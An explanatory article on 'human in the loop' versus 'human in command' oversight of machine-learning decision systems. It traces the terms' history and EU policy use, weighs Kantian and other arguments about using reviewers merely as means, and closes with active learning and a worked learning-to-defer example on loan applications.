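# Human in command or human in the loop: how machine-learning systems use people in making decisions

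## The two designs and where their names come from

"Human in the loop" and "human in command" describe two ways of involving people in decisions that computers make or shape. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person supplies an input, a check or an approval in an otherwise automatic process. In a human-in-command design, people oversee the system's whole activity and its effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. Engineers, lawyers and policymakers now apply both phrases mainly to machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use such software to score and sort people.

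Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past home loans to estimate the chance that a new applicant will default. In one design, the software marks each application "accept" or "refuse", and a loan officer must approve the result before the bank writes to the applicant. The officer is in the loop. She reviews one file at a time, but she did not choose the model, the cut-off score or the number of files she must clear in a day.

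In the other arrangement, managers, staff representatives and perhaps customers decide whether the bank should use a model for home loans at all before it scores anybody. They might allow it for small extensions of an existing loan but not for first mortgages. They also choose which data it may use, review who was refused over a year, and withdraw the model if they dislike what they find. These people are in command, although they don't need to read individual applications.

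Writers on the subject commonly add two more positions. A person on the loop watches a system that runs by itself and may step in. For example, the refusal letters go out automatically, but the officer can stop one. A person out of the loop has no regular part in the decision.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are easy to confuse because in both designs an officer sits at a screen with a button. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop, as a "gate", if no decision can take effect without her, and on the loop, as a "switch", if the decision takes effect unless she acts. The two are one level apart on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux hold that this step changes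 the person's role in kind. Their test is purely causal, so an officer who approves every file without reading it is still in the loop, because no decision takes effect until she approves it.

The answer also depends on which decision is being made. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The same driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but for emergency braking can at most adjust the thresholds beforehand.

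### Origins in control engineering

The loop was originally a control loop, a circuit in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical reports by hand for the earliest references to a human in the loop. The first clear one they found in print was in a 1958 progress report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were already using the phrase in conversation in the 1940s. The early uses mostly concern aiming missiles, where designers needed precision and stability and had a human operator in the circuit.

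That operator was hard to describe mathematically. Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor observed in 1954 that people adjust to whatever controls they are given. This helped the designer, who could count on the operator to make the best of a poor system, but it also meant that an equation describing a person at one set of controls would fail for the same person at another. Their remedy, which Anderson and Fort quote, was to keep the operator's task mathematically simple and, where practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number, so an engineer can describe it in one line and build the rest of the system around it.

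More broadly, Birmingham thought that mechanical parts should replace people wherever feasible, but that if safety required a person to stay and monitor the machine, that person might as well also do the work of any part they could outperform. From the start, then, the same person could be both monitor and component, but Birmingham and Taylor used "human in the loop" to mean the component.

Over the following decades, people used the phrase more widely and more loosely. Anderson and Fort found it used in 1979 for a person who chose settings in a program that turned graphs into equations, because the computer could not yet choose them efficiently enough. In 1985 it described an operator hidden behind a supposedly automatic interface, and in 1988 a simulation in which people act in real time. By the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers were regularly using it for a person who trains an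 algorithm, for instance by supplying the correct answers it learns from. Unlike the loan officer, the trainer works before or between decisions and may never hear of the people the finished system will judge.

"Out of the loop" has a similar history. Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo space programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases of 1963 and thought the matter often came down to semantics. Later writers disagreed about how far removed a person had to be. Some used the phrase for weapons that fire without human input, and a critic replied that people still design, position and program such weapons. "On the loop" appeared in print in 2000, in work on devices that let people feel the surface of virtual museum objects. It later took on its present meaning of watching an automated process, such as the planning of drone missions.

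Current usage is more consistent but still loose. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies all three terms to AI systems that write software. In the loop, a person approves every consequential action before it runs. On the loop, the person intervenes only on exceptions. Out of the loop, the system acts alone "with occasional guidance", so a person apparently still has some role. The expectation that people will leave the loop in stages has also lasted. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, expected that as confidence grew "we can incrementally release the human".

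### How "in command" entered European policy

"Human in command" came from politics. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body of the European Union that represents organised civil society, including employers and trade unions. On 31 May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion on the consequences of AI for the economy, employment and society. The rapporteur, the member who drafts and presents an opinion, was Catelijne Muller of the Workers' Group. The EESC passed it by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

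The opinion recommended a "human-in-command" approach, under which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times. When the EESC announced the opinion, Muller argued that people should also decide "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life, and that it is "up to us" whether machines should do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions. The opinion gave the assessment of mortgage applications as one example of AI's increasing effect on people's lives, and called for a decision on which choices to hand over to AI. It also applied the phrase "human-in-command" to individual jobs, saying that workers should help develop the systems they work with so that they keep enough autonomy and control over their work and still take some pleasure in it.

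In March 2018 the European Commission announced that it would set up an expert group on AI. EU Reporter recorded that Muller welcomed this as an answer to the requests in the opinion. The Commission published the group's first draft guidelines for comment in December 2018. Their requirement on human oversight did not yet use the labels "human in command", "in the loop" and "on the loop". It called for more or earlier human intervention where a system had a greater impact on society, and for users, especially at work, to be free to depart from a system's recommendation. The EESC repeated its call for a human-in-command approach in January 2019. On 8 April 2019 the Commission published the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which named all three approaches as ways to achieve oversight.

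The expert group defined the three as follows:

- **Human in the loop** is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".
- **Human on the loop** is the capability for human intervention during the design of the system, together with monitoring of its operation.
- **Human in command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a particular situation.

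Anderson and Fort credit this group with coining or borrowing "human in command" in 2019. They note some online uses from 2017 but connect these with the group's development. However, the EESC adopted its opinion nine months before the Commission announced the group, which counts against that connection. The group defines "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every cycle, which is looser than the definition Baum and Laux later gave. It would cover an officer who can veto the letter as well as one who must approve it before it is sent.

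### Component and overseer

Anderson and Fort's larger complaint is that the whole family of terms rests on two incompatible pictures of the person. One is the component of 1954, which engineers simplify and eventually remove. The other is an overseer who stands outside the system and answers for what it does. An engineer with the first picture measures progress by how little the person has left to do, while the ethics guidelines need a person whose role matters. They ask, "If we succeed in removing ourselves, then why do we need an ethics?"

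On their reading, the expert group avoided the conflict by leaving out the sense in which a person is a component of the system. All three of its definitions put the person outside the system, and each gives them a wider role than the last. In the first the person steers the system, in the second they steer and watch it, and in the third they decide on its use as a whole. People still label data and feed algorithms, but the 2019 wording doesn't cover the machine-learning sense of "human in the loop", which is the person who trains an algorithm.

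Engineers who have never heard of Birmingham are not bound by the phrase's old meaning and may mean something quite decent by it. The two meanings also do not strictly contradict each other, since one person can be a component at one time and an overseer at another. Baum and Laux allow for this, but they also think that a person whose action the process needs in order to run is poorly placed to judge it from outside. They recommend a second overseer, higher in the organisation and independent of the first. The practical half of Anderson and Fort's case therefore still holds, and a person whom a bank describes to its regulator as an overseer may in practice be working as an amplifier.

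Anderson and Fort object to "in command" for a different reason. They argue that the term covers every problem that might arise with an AI system, so nobody can ask an engineer to design a system to meet it. Even the power to shut the system down is hard to apply as a requirement when the AI is part of a factory's production line, because staff cannot switch it off every time there is a fault. They fear that the phrase gives a false sense of security, and they would rather rate how much each group of people takes part in making the technology.

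The phrase has been used loosely. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reported Muller herself linking it in 2018 to a narrower condition than her "if, when and how", namely that a machine might make a decision provided a human being could explain its reasons. A counter-opinion at the EESC (2025) used the Workers' Group's slogan in a case against further protections for workers, arguing that EU legislation on AI already followed the human-in-command principle and that existing law on AI at work was sufficient.

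The bank in the opening example could make the idea of human command concrete by writing down who may suspend the model, on what evidence, and whom they must consult before they bring it back. Until it does, anyone outside the bank will find it very hard to check a claim that humans are in command.

### AI in the loop

A separate criticism comes from within computer science. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop. They use the first term for systems in which the software is in charge and takes corrections or advice from people, and the second for systems in which a person makes the decision and the software assists. If an AI-in-the-loop system lost its software, people would continue the work, perhaps more slowly.

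They pair examples from several fields, and the finance pair is similar to the loan example. In fraud detection, software analyses transactions and flags suspicious ones for people to confirm. In investment advice, a human adviser decides the strategy with the help of the software's market analyses and recommendations.

This difference in control leads to two others. The first is the source of bias, on which the paper is not quite consistent. An early passage attributes bias in human-in-the-loop systems mainly to the human experts and the data, and bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the algorithm and model. In the later discussion, human-in-the-loop systems are exposed to bias in the historical data and expert knowledge that went into the model, while AI-in-the-loop systems are also exposed to bias in how people interpret the software's output. The later version is more useful because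 it covers cases where the tool is sound but the person using it is biased, such as an adviser who trusts only the analyses that agree with her.

The other difference is how the designs are evaluated. For a fraud detector, developers can report accuracy, precision (the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of fraudulent transactions it flags). These figures are little help in judging whether the investment adviser's clients end up better off. To find that out, someone has to study the adviser and the software together, and compare the results with and without each.

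The available definitions also classify the fraud example differently. If the bank blocks no payment until a person confirms, that person is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, and no decision can happen without her. Yet Natarajan and colleagues class the software as in charge. There is some reason for this, because the software picks the transactions she sees. She can therefore be indispensable to a decision without controlling it. Natarajan and colleagues add that one kind of system usually sits inside the other. Spotting dangerous combinations of drugs, for example, is a narrow, well-defined task that suits automation with human help, but it is part of general diagnosis, a broader task in which the doctor should decide.

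### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing* and reject the loop metaphor for most of the systems it is now applied to. They point out that a loop is a path that returns to where it began. Remote control of a robot has one, because information travels from the sensors to the operator and instructions travel back to the actuators. A deployed decision system draws information from many places and issues a result, but nobody routinely sends that result back to each source, so there is no loop for a person to be in.

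Wilson and colleagues suspect that the phrase "human in the loop" survives because "in the loop" also has an everyday meaning. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything. A seller can use the phrase in this weak sense while the buyer takes it to mean that a person directs the system. Wilson and colleagues call the result "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is. The reassurance may also be false. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses occurring in decision-making tasks.

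Wilson and colleagues' argument about loops is conceptual. They did not survey deployed systems, though they propose to study how people work with them. They accept one real loop in machine learning, interactive training, in which people's feedback improves the model, but observe that its designers did not intend it as oversight. The home loan example suggests another, slower loop, since a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid and may retrain its model on the results. Those results do not cover the applicants the bank refused, who never had a loan to repay. This loop also need not include the officer who approved the refusals, even though that officer is called the "human in the loop".

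The phrase is too common to abandon, and it does little harm when a writer also states what the person can see, when she can act, and what her actions change.

### Both designs in one system

The two designs can coexist, because a human in the loop takes part in individual decisions and a human in command has authority over the whole system. A bank may have officers who approve every refusal and a committee that can withdraw the model. If the officers approve refusals but nobody can withdraw the model, the bank has humans in the loop but no one in command. A committee with that power might instead let the software decide small loans unaided, which leaves people in command but no one in the loop for those loans.

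In a small lending firm, the owner might both choose the software and sign each loan. In a large bank, the people who command the system seldom approve its results, and the applicant, called the "decision subject" in this field, normally does neither. Muller's "us" includes the applicant, but only as one citizen among many, far removed from the decision on any particular mortgage.

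## When is a person treated merely as a means?

A bank that keeps a loan officer in its process as a mere component may be wronging her. The usual explanation of this wrong comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. His "formula of humanity", which Samuel Kerstein quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". To treat someone as an end is, roughly, to respect them as a person with purposes and judgement of their own. To instrumentalise someone, or treat them merely as a means, is to use them for another person's end without that respect.

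One person can use another as a means without treating them merely as a means. O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, gives the example of cashing a cheque. The customer uses the bank teller to get money, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living, but neither wrongs the other. Employers use employees in the same way, so a job is not objectionable just because somebody uses the person who does it.

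Philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds. Kerstein suspects that there is no single idea behind it, only several overlapping ones, and applying them to the same job leads to different answers. Suppose the loan officer is a reviewer, someone who checks or approves a machine's results, and she clears 240 files in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. Her contract describes her as the person who decides. Her manager asks her to explain if she overrides the model (departs from its result) more than a few times a week, but nobody asks her to explain an approval.

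### Could she agree to it?

On Onora O'Neill's account, we use people merely as means when we involve them in a scheme to which they "could not in principle consent". Her main example, taken from Kant, is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he has no intention of doing so. The lender agrees to make a loan, but he can't agree to the deception, because it works only while he doesn't know about it. Coercion also rules out consent, since a mugger will take the wallet whatever the victim says.

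To apply this test to the loan officer, we have to know what the bank wants from her. Kerstein proposes that we use people "through" their capacities, an idea that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *How to Treat Persons* singles out for praise. The bank may want to use her knowledge of lending to catch the model's mistakes. She can understand that plan and agree to it. But suppose her managers know nobody can judge a mortgage in two minutes, and want only a name on the file in case an applicant complains. They are then using her capacity to take the blame while telling her they need her judgement. She cannot consent to a plan they have hidden from her, so on O'Neill's test they use her merely as a means, even if they pay her well.

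Now suppose the bank tells the officer in a new contract that her job is to sign, and that the pace rules out careful reading. The bank is not deceiving her, and if she is free to turn the job down, she can consent to it. The bank then passes O'Neill's test, although she spends her day exactly as before.

It may be hard to tell whether an officer is free to turn down the job. O'Neill argues that what looks like an ordinary sale can be coercive when one party is desperate, and she concedes that coercion is hard to identify in complicated institutions. An officer with savings and other offers is freer to refuse than one who would lose her home without the salary, even if both sign the same contract.

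The possible-consent test also rules out some acts that seem innocent. Kerstein mentions a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger, and a man who lies to his sister-in-law about his plans so that she will not give away his wife's surprise party. The jogger cannot consent, and neither can the sister-in-law, because telling her would spoil the surprise. Few people would say that either has been wronged.

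### Did she agree to it?

A simpler test is actual consent, meaning only that the person agreed. The loan officer signed a contract, so the bank seems to pass. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld's stricter version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires genuine consent to being used in a particular manner, and requires the user to make the use conditional on that consent as a matter of moral principle. Someone who joined the bank ten years ago to assess borrowers did not thereby agree to approve a model's assessments. A manager who would have moved her to the new task whatever she said also fails this version, even if she is willing.

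Kerstein's counterexamples suggest that a person's actual consent is not always necessary, or always enough, to avoid treating them merely as a means. A doctor may enrol an unconscious patient in a study because only the experimental treatment could save the patient's life. The patient has not consented, but the doctor hardly seems to be exploiting the patient. In another case, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it without being threatened, yet many people would say he is using her merely as a means.

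Another reason O'Neill rejects actual consent is that it is "opaque", according to Ethics Summarily's *Between Consenting Adults* (2006), a summary of her essay of that name. People may agree to a proposal without agreeing to the part of it that matters morally. The officer might read the clauses on salary and hours closely and overlook the one that makes her answerable for refusals. Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, goes further and argues that some of our duties to one another do not depend on consent at all. For example, if a bank has a duty not to humiliate its staff, it may still have that duty after they sign a contract that permits humiliation.

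### Shared purposes and attitudes

Other tests concern purposes. In one version that Kerstein discusses, we use someone merely as a means if she cannot share the immediate end for which we use her. She cannot share it if pursuing it would defeat some end of her own that she would refuse to give up, even if she knew what was at stake. The loan officer can share the end of lending fairly, even if the work is dull, but she can hardly share the end of having someone to blame, because that would defeat her aim of keeping her job and her good name. Disclosing the plan in her contract does not help the bank, because she may accept it for the salary without being able to share its purpose.

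This test is also too strict. Two tennis players competing for a title can't share each other's aim of winning it, but they do nothing wrong by playing. Employers and employees often have opposing aims too, most obviously over pay. An unshared aim is therefore a reason to examine a job more closely, but isn't enough on its own to condemn it.

Derek Parfit took the word "merely" more literally. In his rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, ignoring their welfare and moral claims and being willing to treat them in any way that serves our aims. But he doubted that this is always wrong. His example is a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool but pays for his coffee, and so seems to do her no wrong. Similarly, a manager might regard loan officers as mere tools but give them proper time and authority because the regulator inspects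 the bank. Another manager might be fond of the staff and still enforce the two-minute limit. Attitudes are also hard to locate in a large organisation, where the people who set the pace may never meet the people who work at it.

Parfit proposes that we do not use people merely as means if we take care to use them only in ways to which they could rationally consent. This means that they have sufficient reasons to agree, which can include the good of strangers. If the officer's checks save many applicants from wrongful refusals, she may have sufficient reason to agree to the work even if she objects to it.

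Kerstein worries that this may permit too much. Suppose a bystander opens a trapdoor under a man on a bridge, so that his body stops a train that would have killed five people. The man arguably has sufficient reason to agree, because five lives are at stake, although he also has sufficient reason to refuse. By similar reasoning, a bank could answer almost any complaint from its reviewers by citing the number of applicants they protect.

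### Treating a person as a thing

Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, was writing mainly about sex and pornography, but she also considers workers and slaves. She lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

- as a tool (instrumentality)
- as lacking self-determination (denial of autonomy)
- as lacking agency (inertness)
- as interchangeable with other people or things (fungibility)
- as something one may break or break into (violability)
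- as something one can own, buy or sell (ownership)
- as something whose experiences and feelings need not count (denial of subjectivity)

She regards "objectification" as a loose term and declines to say how many of these features it takes.

Karl Marx's account of factory workers shows that some of these features can be present without the others. Nussbaum sets aside whether the account is true, but reads it as saying that capitalists treat workers as tools without autonomy, and as interchangeable with one another and at times with machines. On this reading, capitalists don't treat workers as inert, because they value workers for their activity. Most of this fits the loan officer. The bank needs her to keep approving files, any trained colleague could replace her, and the bank might replace her with software if the law allowed it.

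Nussbaum thinks that one can treat people as interchangeable and still as autonomous, provided they are interchangeable with other autonomous people. Two judges on a rota are interchangeable in this way, since either could take the case and whichever one does will decide it. The loan officer's position is worse because her manager penalises independent judgement by questioning her overrides but never her approvals. This is true even if the contract is candid and the salary good, so a job that passed O'Neill's test is still objectionable by Nussbaum's list. The results differ because O'Neill is concerned with how the bank obtained the officer's participation, and Nussbaum with how the bank treats her once she is there.

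Nussbaum also thinks context matters. She sees nothing wrong with using her lover's stomach as a pillow if he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. Likewise, an hour of routine approvals may be harmless in a job that also includes meeting borrowers and training new staff, but such approvals are harder to defend when they make up someone's whole working life.

### Wiener and the reverse centaur

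Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, objected to the work itself. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that chaining a person to an oar as a source of power degrades them, and that giving them a repetitive factory task that needs hardly any of their mind is almost as degrading. He thought that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers makes them parts of a machine, even though they are flesh and blood. The consent tests do not capture his objection to wasting a person's abilities, because the loan officer might know about that waste and agree to it.

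The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow is more concerned with who is in charge. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he borrows the term "centaur" for someone who directs a machine and gains its strength, much as the mythical creature combines human judgement with the power of a horse. In a "reverse centaur" the machine sets the work and the person helps it. He expanded the idea into a book in 2026. Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026) describes the book with the examples of a driver who must deliver without stopping, a warehouse worker who gets no breaks, and a programmer who must review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

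Doctorow's main example of a human in the loop is a freelance journalist. In 2025 American newspapers carried a summer reading guide, produced by the publisher Hearst, that recommended books which did not exist. A chatbot had invented them. The freelancer whose name was on the list apologised, but the reporter Jason Koebler noticed that the same person had written almost all of a 64-page supplement. Koebler had once worked on similar lists as one of three interns, with an experienced journalist supervising them and a fact-checking department behind them. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, and borrows Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for it. (Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control, is a close relative.)

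He contrasts this with his own use of AI. He wanted to quote something from a podcast but had forgotten which one, so he ran a transcription program on the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, searched the text, and checked the quotation against the recording. He chose the tool and the task, and could have dropped either.

Doctorow's 2026 book uses this contrast as a general explanation of why some people hate AI tools and others love them. In a passage that Solove (2026) quotes in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Doctorow bets that the people who hate AI tools had them imposed on them and that the people who love them chose them for themselves. He writes that what matters is "the power relationships of the people who use the device".

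This is only a guess at why people hold the opinions they do. People may freely choose a tool that turns out to be useless, and staff may come to like one that their employer forced on them. Doctorow also admits that nobody knows whether the freelancer's boss told him to use AI, and infers from the workload that he had no other way to finish. But that inference is reasonable, and it relies on the pace of the work, which an outsider can check. The same software would leave the loan officer with a very different job if she could decide how long to spend on a file.

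### What defenders of such work can reply

People divided work into small, repetitive tasks long before there was software. "Computer" was once a job title, and Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, mentions three women who held it at NASA: Dorothy Vaughan, Lessie Hunter and Vivian Adair. If nobody objected to a task when a supervisor assigned it, it would be strange to condemn the same task because a model now assigns it.

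That is right, but neither critic needs to deny it, and an old practice can still be a bad one. Wiener compared the factory with the galley, which is much older than factories or software. Doctorow tells readers to move "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses", a line that Pennisi (2026) quotes with approval in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*. Guest also says that the same device can affect two people differently. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using a calculator, but a child who has not learned to add may never learn. An experienced loan officer and a trainee might differ in the same way, since only the officer has learned to assess a borrower without the model.

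Defenders can also point out that the officer is paid and has agreed to the work. Both facts matter, and being paid gives her a purpose of her own in doing it, but they don't settle the question. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) reports that many people believe a job can wrongfully exploit a worker even if both sides consent and benefit. Faraci defends the view that outsiders may still be right to leave such arrangements alone. A regulator who abolished the officer's job could leave her worse off, but that is no objection to giving her ten minutes per file.

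The best reply is that a dull task can serve a purpose the worker shares. Someone who checks the labels on bags of donated blood may find the work tedious but care very much that patients get the right blood. Her work serves that purpose only if the mislabelled bags she rejects are not sent out anyway. Similarly, a loan officer has a reason to do the work besides her salary if her overrides sometimes spare a family a mistaken refusal and she hears about it afterwards.

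### The person the decision is about

Such a system may instrumentalise the decision subject, here the mortgage applicant, as well as the worker, though it is less obvious that the bank uses the applicant at all. On an account that Kerstein sets out, we use people only if we intend their presence or participation to help us reach our end. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. The bank uses a successful applicant to earn interest. A refused applicant is more like the spectator, unless the bank goes on to use her data. Kerstein leaves open whether using information about people counts as using them.

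The applicant may still have a complaint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant thought we can fail to treat people as ends without using them, for instance by showing them contempt. Two features on Nussbaum's list are also relevant. The bank treats the applicant as interchangeable with everyone who has the same score, and if nothing she could say about her circumstances would make a difference, it treats her experience as something that need not count.

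Defenders of human review can also argue that, even if a model were as accurate as a person, an applicant might reasonably want her case considered by someone who can recognise that it is unusual. So might a patient or a benefits claimant, who has more at stake. A human check may therefore protect the decision subject's dignity even though it burdens the reviewer. Kant would not let the bank use one person merely as a means to protect the other, because he held the prohibition on doing so to be absolute. Some later philosophers regard the prohibition as a very strong reason, but one that other considerations can outweigh.

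The two-minute job involves no trade-off between the officer and the applicant, because an officer who has no time to consider anyone's circumstances bears the burden without protecting the applicant. Their interests conflict more in a better-designed job. A reviewer who spends all day reading letters from people about to lose their homes does something valuable for them, but the work burdens her somewhat. Her employer can reduce that burden with breaks, varied work and higher pay, without making the applicants worse off.

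### Five questions to ask of a system

No single test settles every case, but the cases where the tests give different results show which facts matter. Five questions bring out those facts. Each is worth asking about both the worker and the decision subject, because the answers often differ.

1. **Who decides whether the system is used and for what?** This includes who can withdraw it, and whether the people who work with it or live with its decisions have any say.
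2. **What can the person see, and in how much time?** A reviewer may see the whole record or only a score. Dividing the working day by the number of cases gives a first estimate of how much she can read. For a decision subject, the question is whether she can see the reasons and the data behind the result.
3. **What happens to them if they disagree?** An employer may formally allow overrides and still discourage them, by requiring an explanation for each one or by counting them against the reviewer. A decision subject may have a right of appeal but no money or time to use it.
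4. **Who bears the blame?** The person whose name is on the decision may not be the person who could have prevented the mistake.
5. **Could they refuse, and what do they gain?** For a worker, this depends on pay, on other jobs and on whether she shares the purpose of the work. A mortgage applicant can perhaps try another bank, but someone who claims a state benefit usually has nowhere else to apply.

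## Algorithms that decide when to ask a person

In the examples so far, a manager decided how many files the loan officer would see. Software can decide that too, and it can also pick the files. There are two main families of methods for this. In active learning, which takes place while a model is still being trained, software picks the examples for which a person should supply the right answer. In learning to defer, the model decides most cases itself and hands, or defers, the rest to a person. The mathematics of both is short and shows exactly what the software takes into account about the person.

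### Buying labels from an "oracle"

Developers train a model on labelled examples, which come with the right answer. Unlabelled examples are often plentiful, but labels can be slow and expensive to get. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking every speech sound in a one-minute recording can take nearly seven hours.

Active learning tries to get by with fewer labels. The usual cycle has four steps:

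1. Developers train a model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. The software runs the model on a large pool of unlabelled examples and measures how unsure it is about each.
3. It sends the examples with the highest uncertainty to an "oracle", the field's term for whoever or whatever supplies the label.
4. It adds the new labels to the training set and starts again, until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

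*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes three ways to measure uncertainty, which can pick different examples. Suppose a model that sorts photographs into three kinds gives one photograph probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another 45%, 30% and 25%. "Least confidence", which uses only the top probability, picks the second photograph, as does "entropy", which uses all three. "Margin" is based on the gap between the top two probabilities and picks the first.

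A model can need far fewer labels when an algorithm chooses which examples a person labels. Settles gives a toy example with 400 points from two overlapping groups. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen points was 70% accurate, while one trained on 30 points chosen because the model was unsure about them was 90% accurate. In a more realistic task, telling messages about baseball from messages about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random choice and 81% with choice by uncertainty.

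The oracle need not be a person. In one project that Settles describes, a laboratory robot chose and ran experiments on yeast, and the "label" was whether the yeast grew. When the oracle is a person, the queries can be hard to label. In 1992 Baum and Lang had people identify images of handwritten characters that a neural network had generated as queries, and many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable character.

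Asking the oracle for a label also costs money. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) gave each annotator a cost from 1 to 10, with higher costs for more accurate annotators, and deducted it from the budget whether or not the label was right. The researchers based these costs on accuracy, not on what the annotators earned.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind the standard active learning cycle: each example has one true label, the oracle always gives it, and every label costs the same. The first two often don't hold when the oracle is a person. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a post is hate speech, and software that allows only one true label must count one of them as wrong. Gruber and colleagues propose separating mistakes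 from reasonable differences and adding a step that chooses which annotator to ask. This would preserve annotators' disagreements in the data, but they would still answer only the questions they were sent.

Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues object in *Power to the People* that "users are people, not oracles". In one experiment they describe, people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but its teachers found the stream of questions annoying, and some reported that they would "turn their brain off". In another experiment, people trained a simulated cook by rewarding what it had just done. The instructions did not let them tell it what to do next, but they tried to by rewarding objects they wanted it to pick up. The cook learned significantly better when the researchers changed the software to accept such guidance, so at least in that case, people could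 usefully give more than the designers had asked for.

### The deferral rule

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied models that can decline to answer in exchange for a fixed penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that somebody must then decide the case, and may do it worse than the model. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. They called their method learning to defer.

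Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem a general form that also allows for a price of asking. In simplified notation, the developer looks for the rule r that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E[(1 − r(x)) · loss(model) + r(x) · (loss(human) + c)]

The symbols mean the following:

- **x** is what the software knows about a case, such as the data in a loan application.
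- **r(x)** is the rule's output for that case: 0 if the model decides and 1 if a person does.
- **loss(model)** is the harm done if the model decides. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.
- **loss(human)** is the same for the person.
- **c** is the price of asking the person, in the same units as the loss. If c is 0.03, asking 100 times costs as much as three wrong decisions.
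- **E** is the expected value, or average, over all the cases that may come in.

Because r(x) is either 0 or 1, only one half of the sum counts in any given case. If the model decides, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong. If a person decides, it is that person's chance of being wrong, plus c. The best rule therefore defers a case whenever

model's chance of error > person's chance of error + c.

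To estimate the person's chance of error, the developers need a record of past decisions and the right answers. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the rule together, because a model of limited power does better if it concentrates on cases the person tends to get wrong. They note that other researchers study the reverse arrangement, in which the expert chooses whether to accept the model's decision.

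### A thousand loan applications

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications. The model's confidence in its decision is 98% for 700 of them, 90% for 200 and 60% for 100, and these figures are accurate, so decisions made with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. The model would make 14 mistakes in the first group, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, for a total of 74. Loan officers err on 5% of applications, so they would make 50 mistakes if they decided all 1,000.

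With c at 0.03, the rule defers an application if the model's chance of error is above 0.05 + 0.03, or 8%. The model keeps the 700 applications where its chance of error is 2% and defers the other 300, where it is 10% or 40%. The model then makes 14 mistakes and the officers make 15, for a total of 29. If c is 0.06, the threshold rises to 11%, and the model keeps the middle group as well. The officers then see only 100 applications, and the total rises to 39 mistakes.

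| Who decides | Mistakes | Mistakes plus price of asking, c = 0.03 | The same, c = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Officers decide 100, the model 900 | 39 | 42 | 45 |
| Officers decide 300, the model 700 | 29 | 38 | 47 |
| Officers alone | 50 | 80 | 110 |

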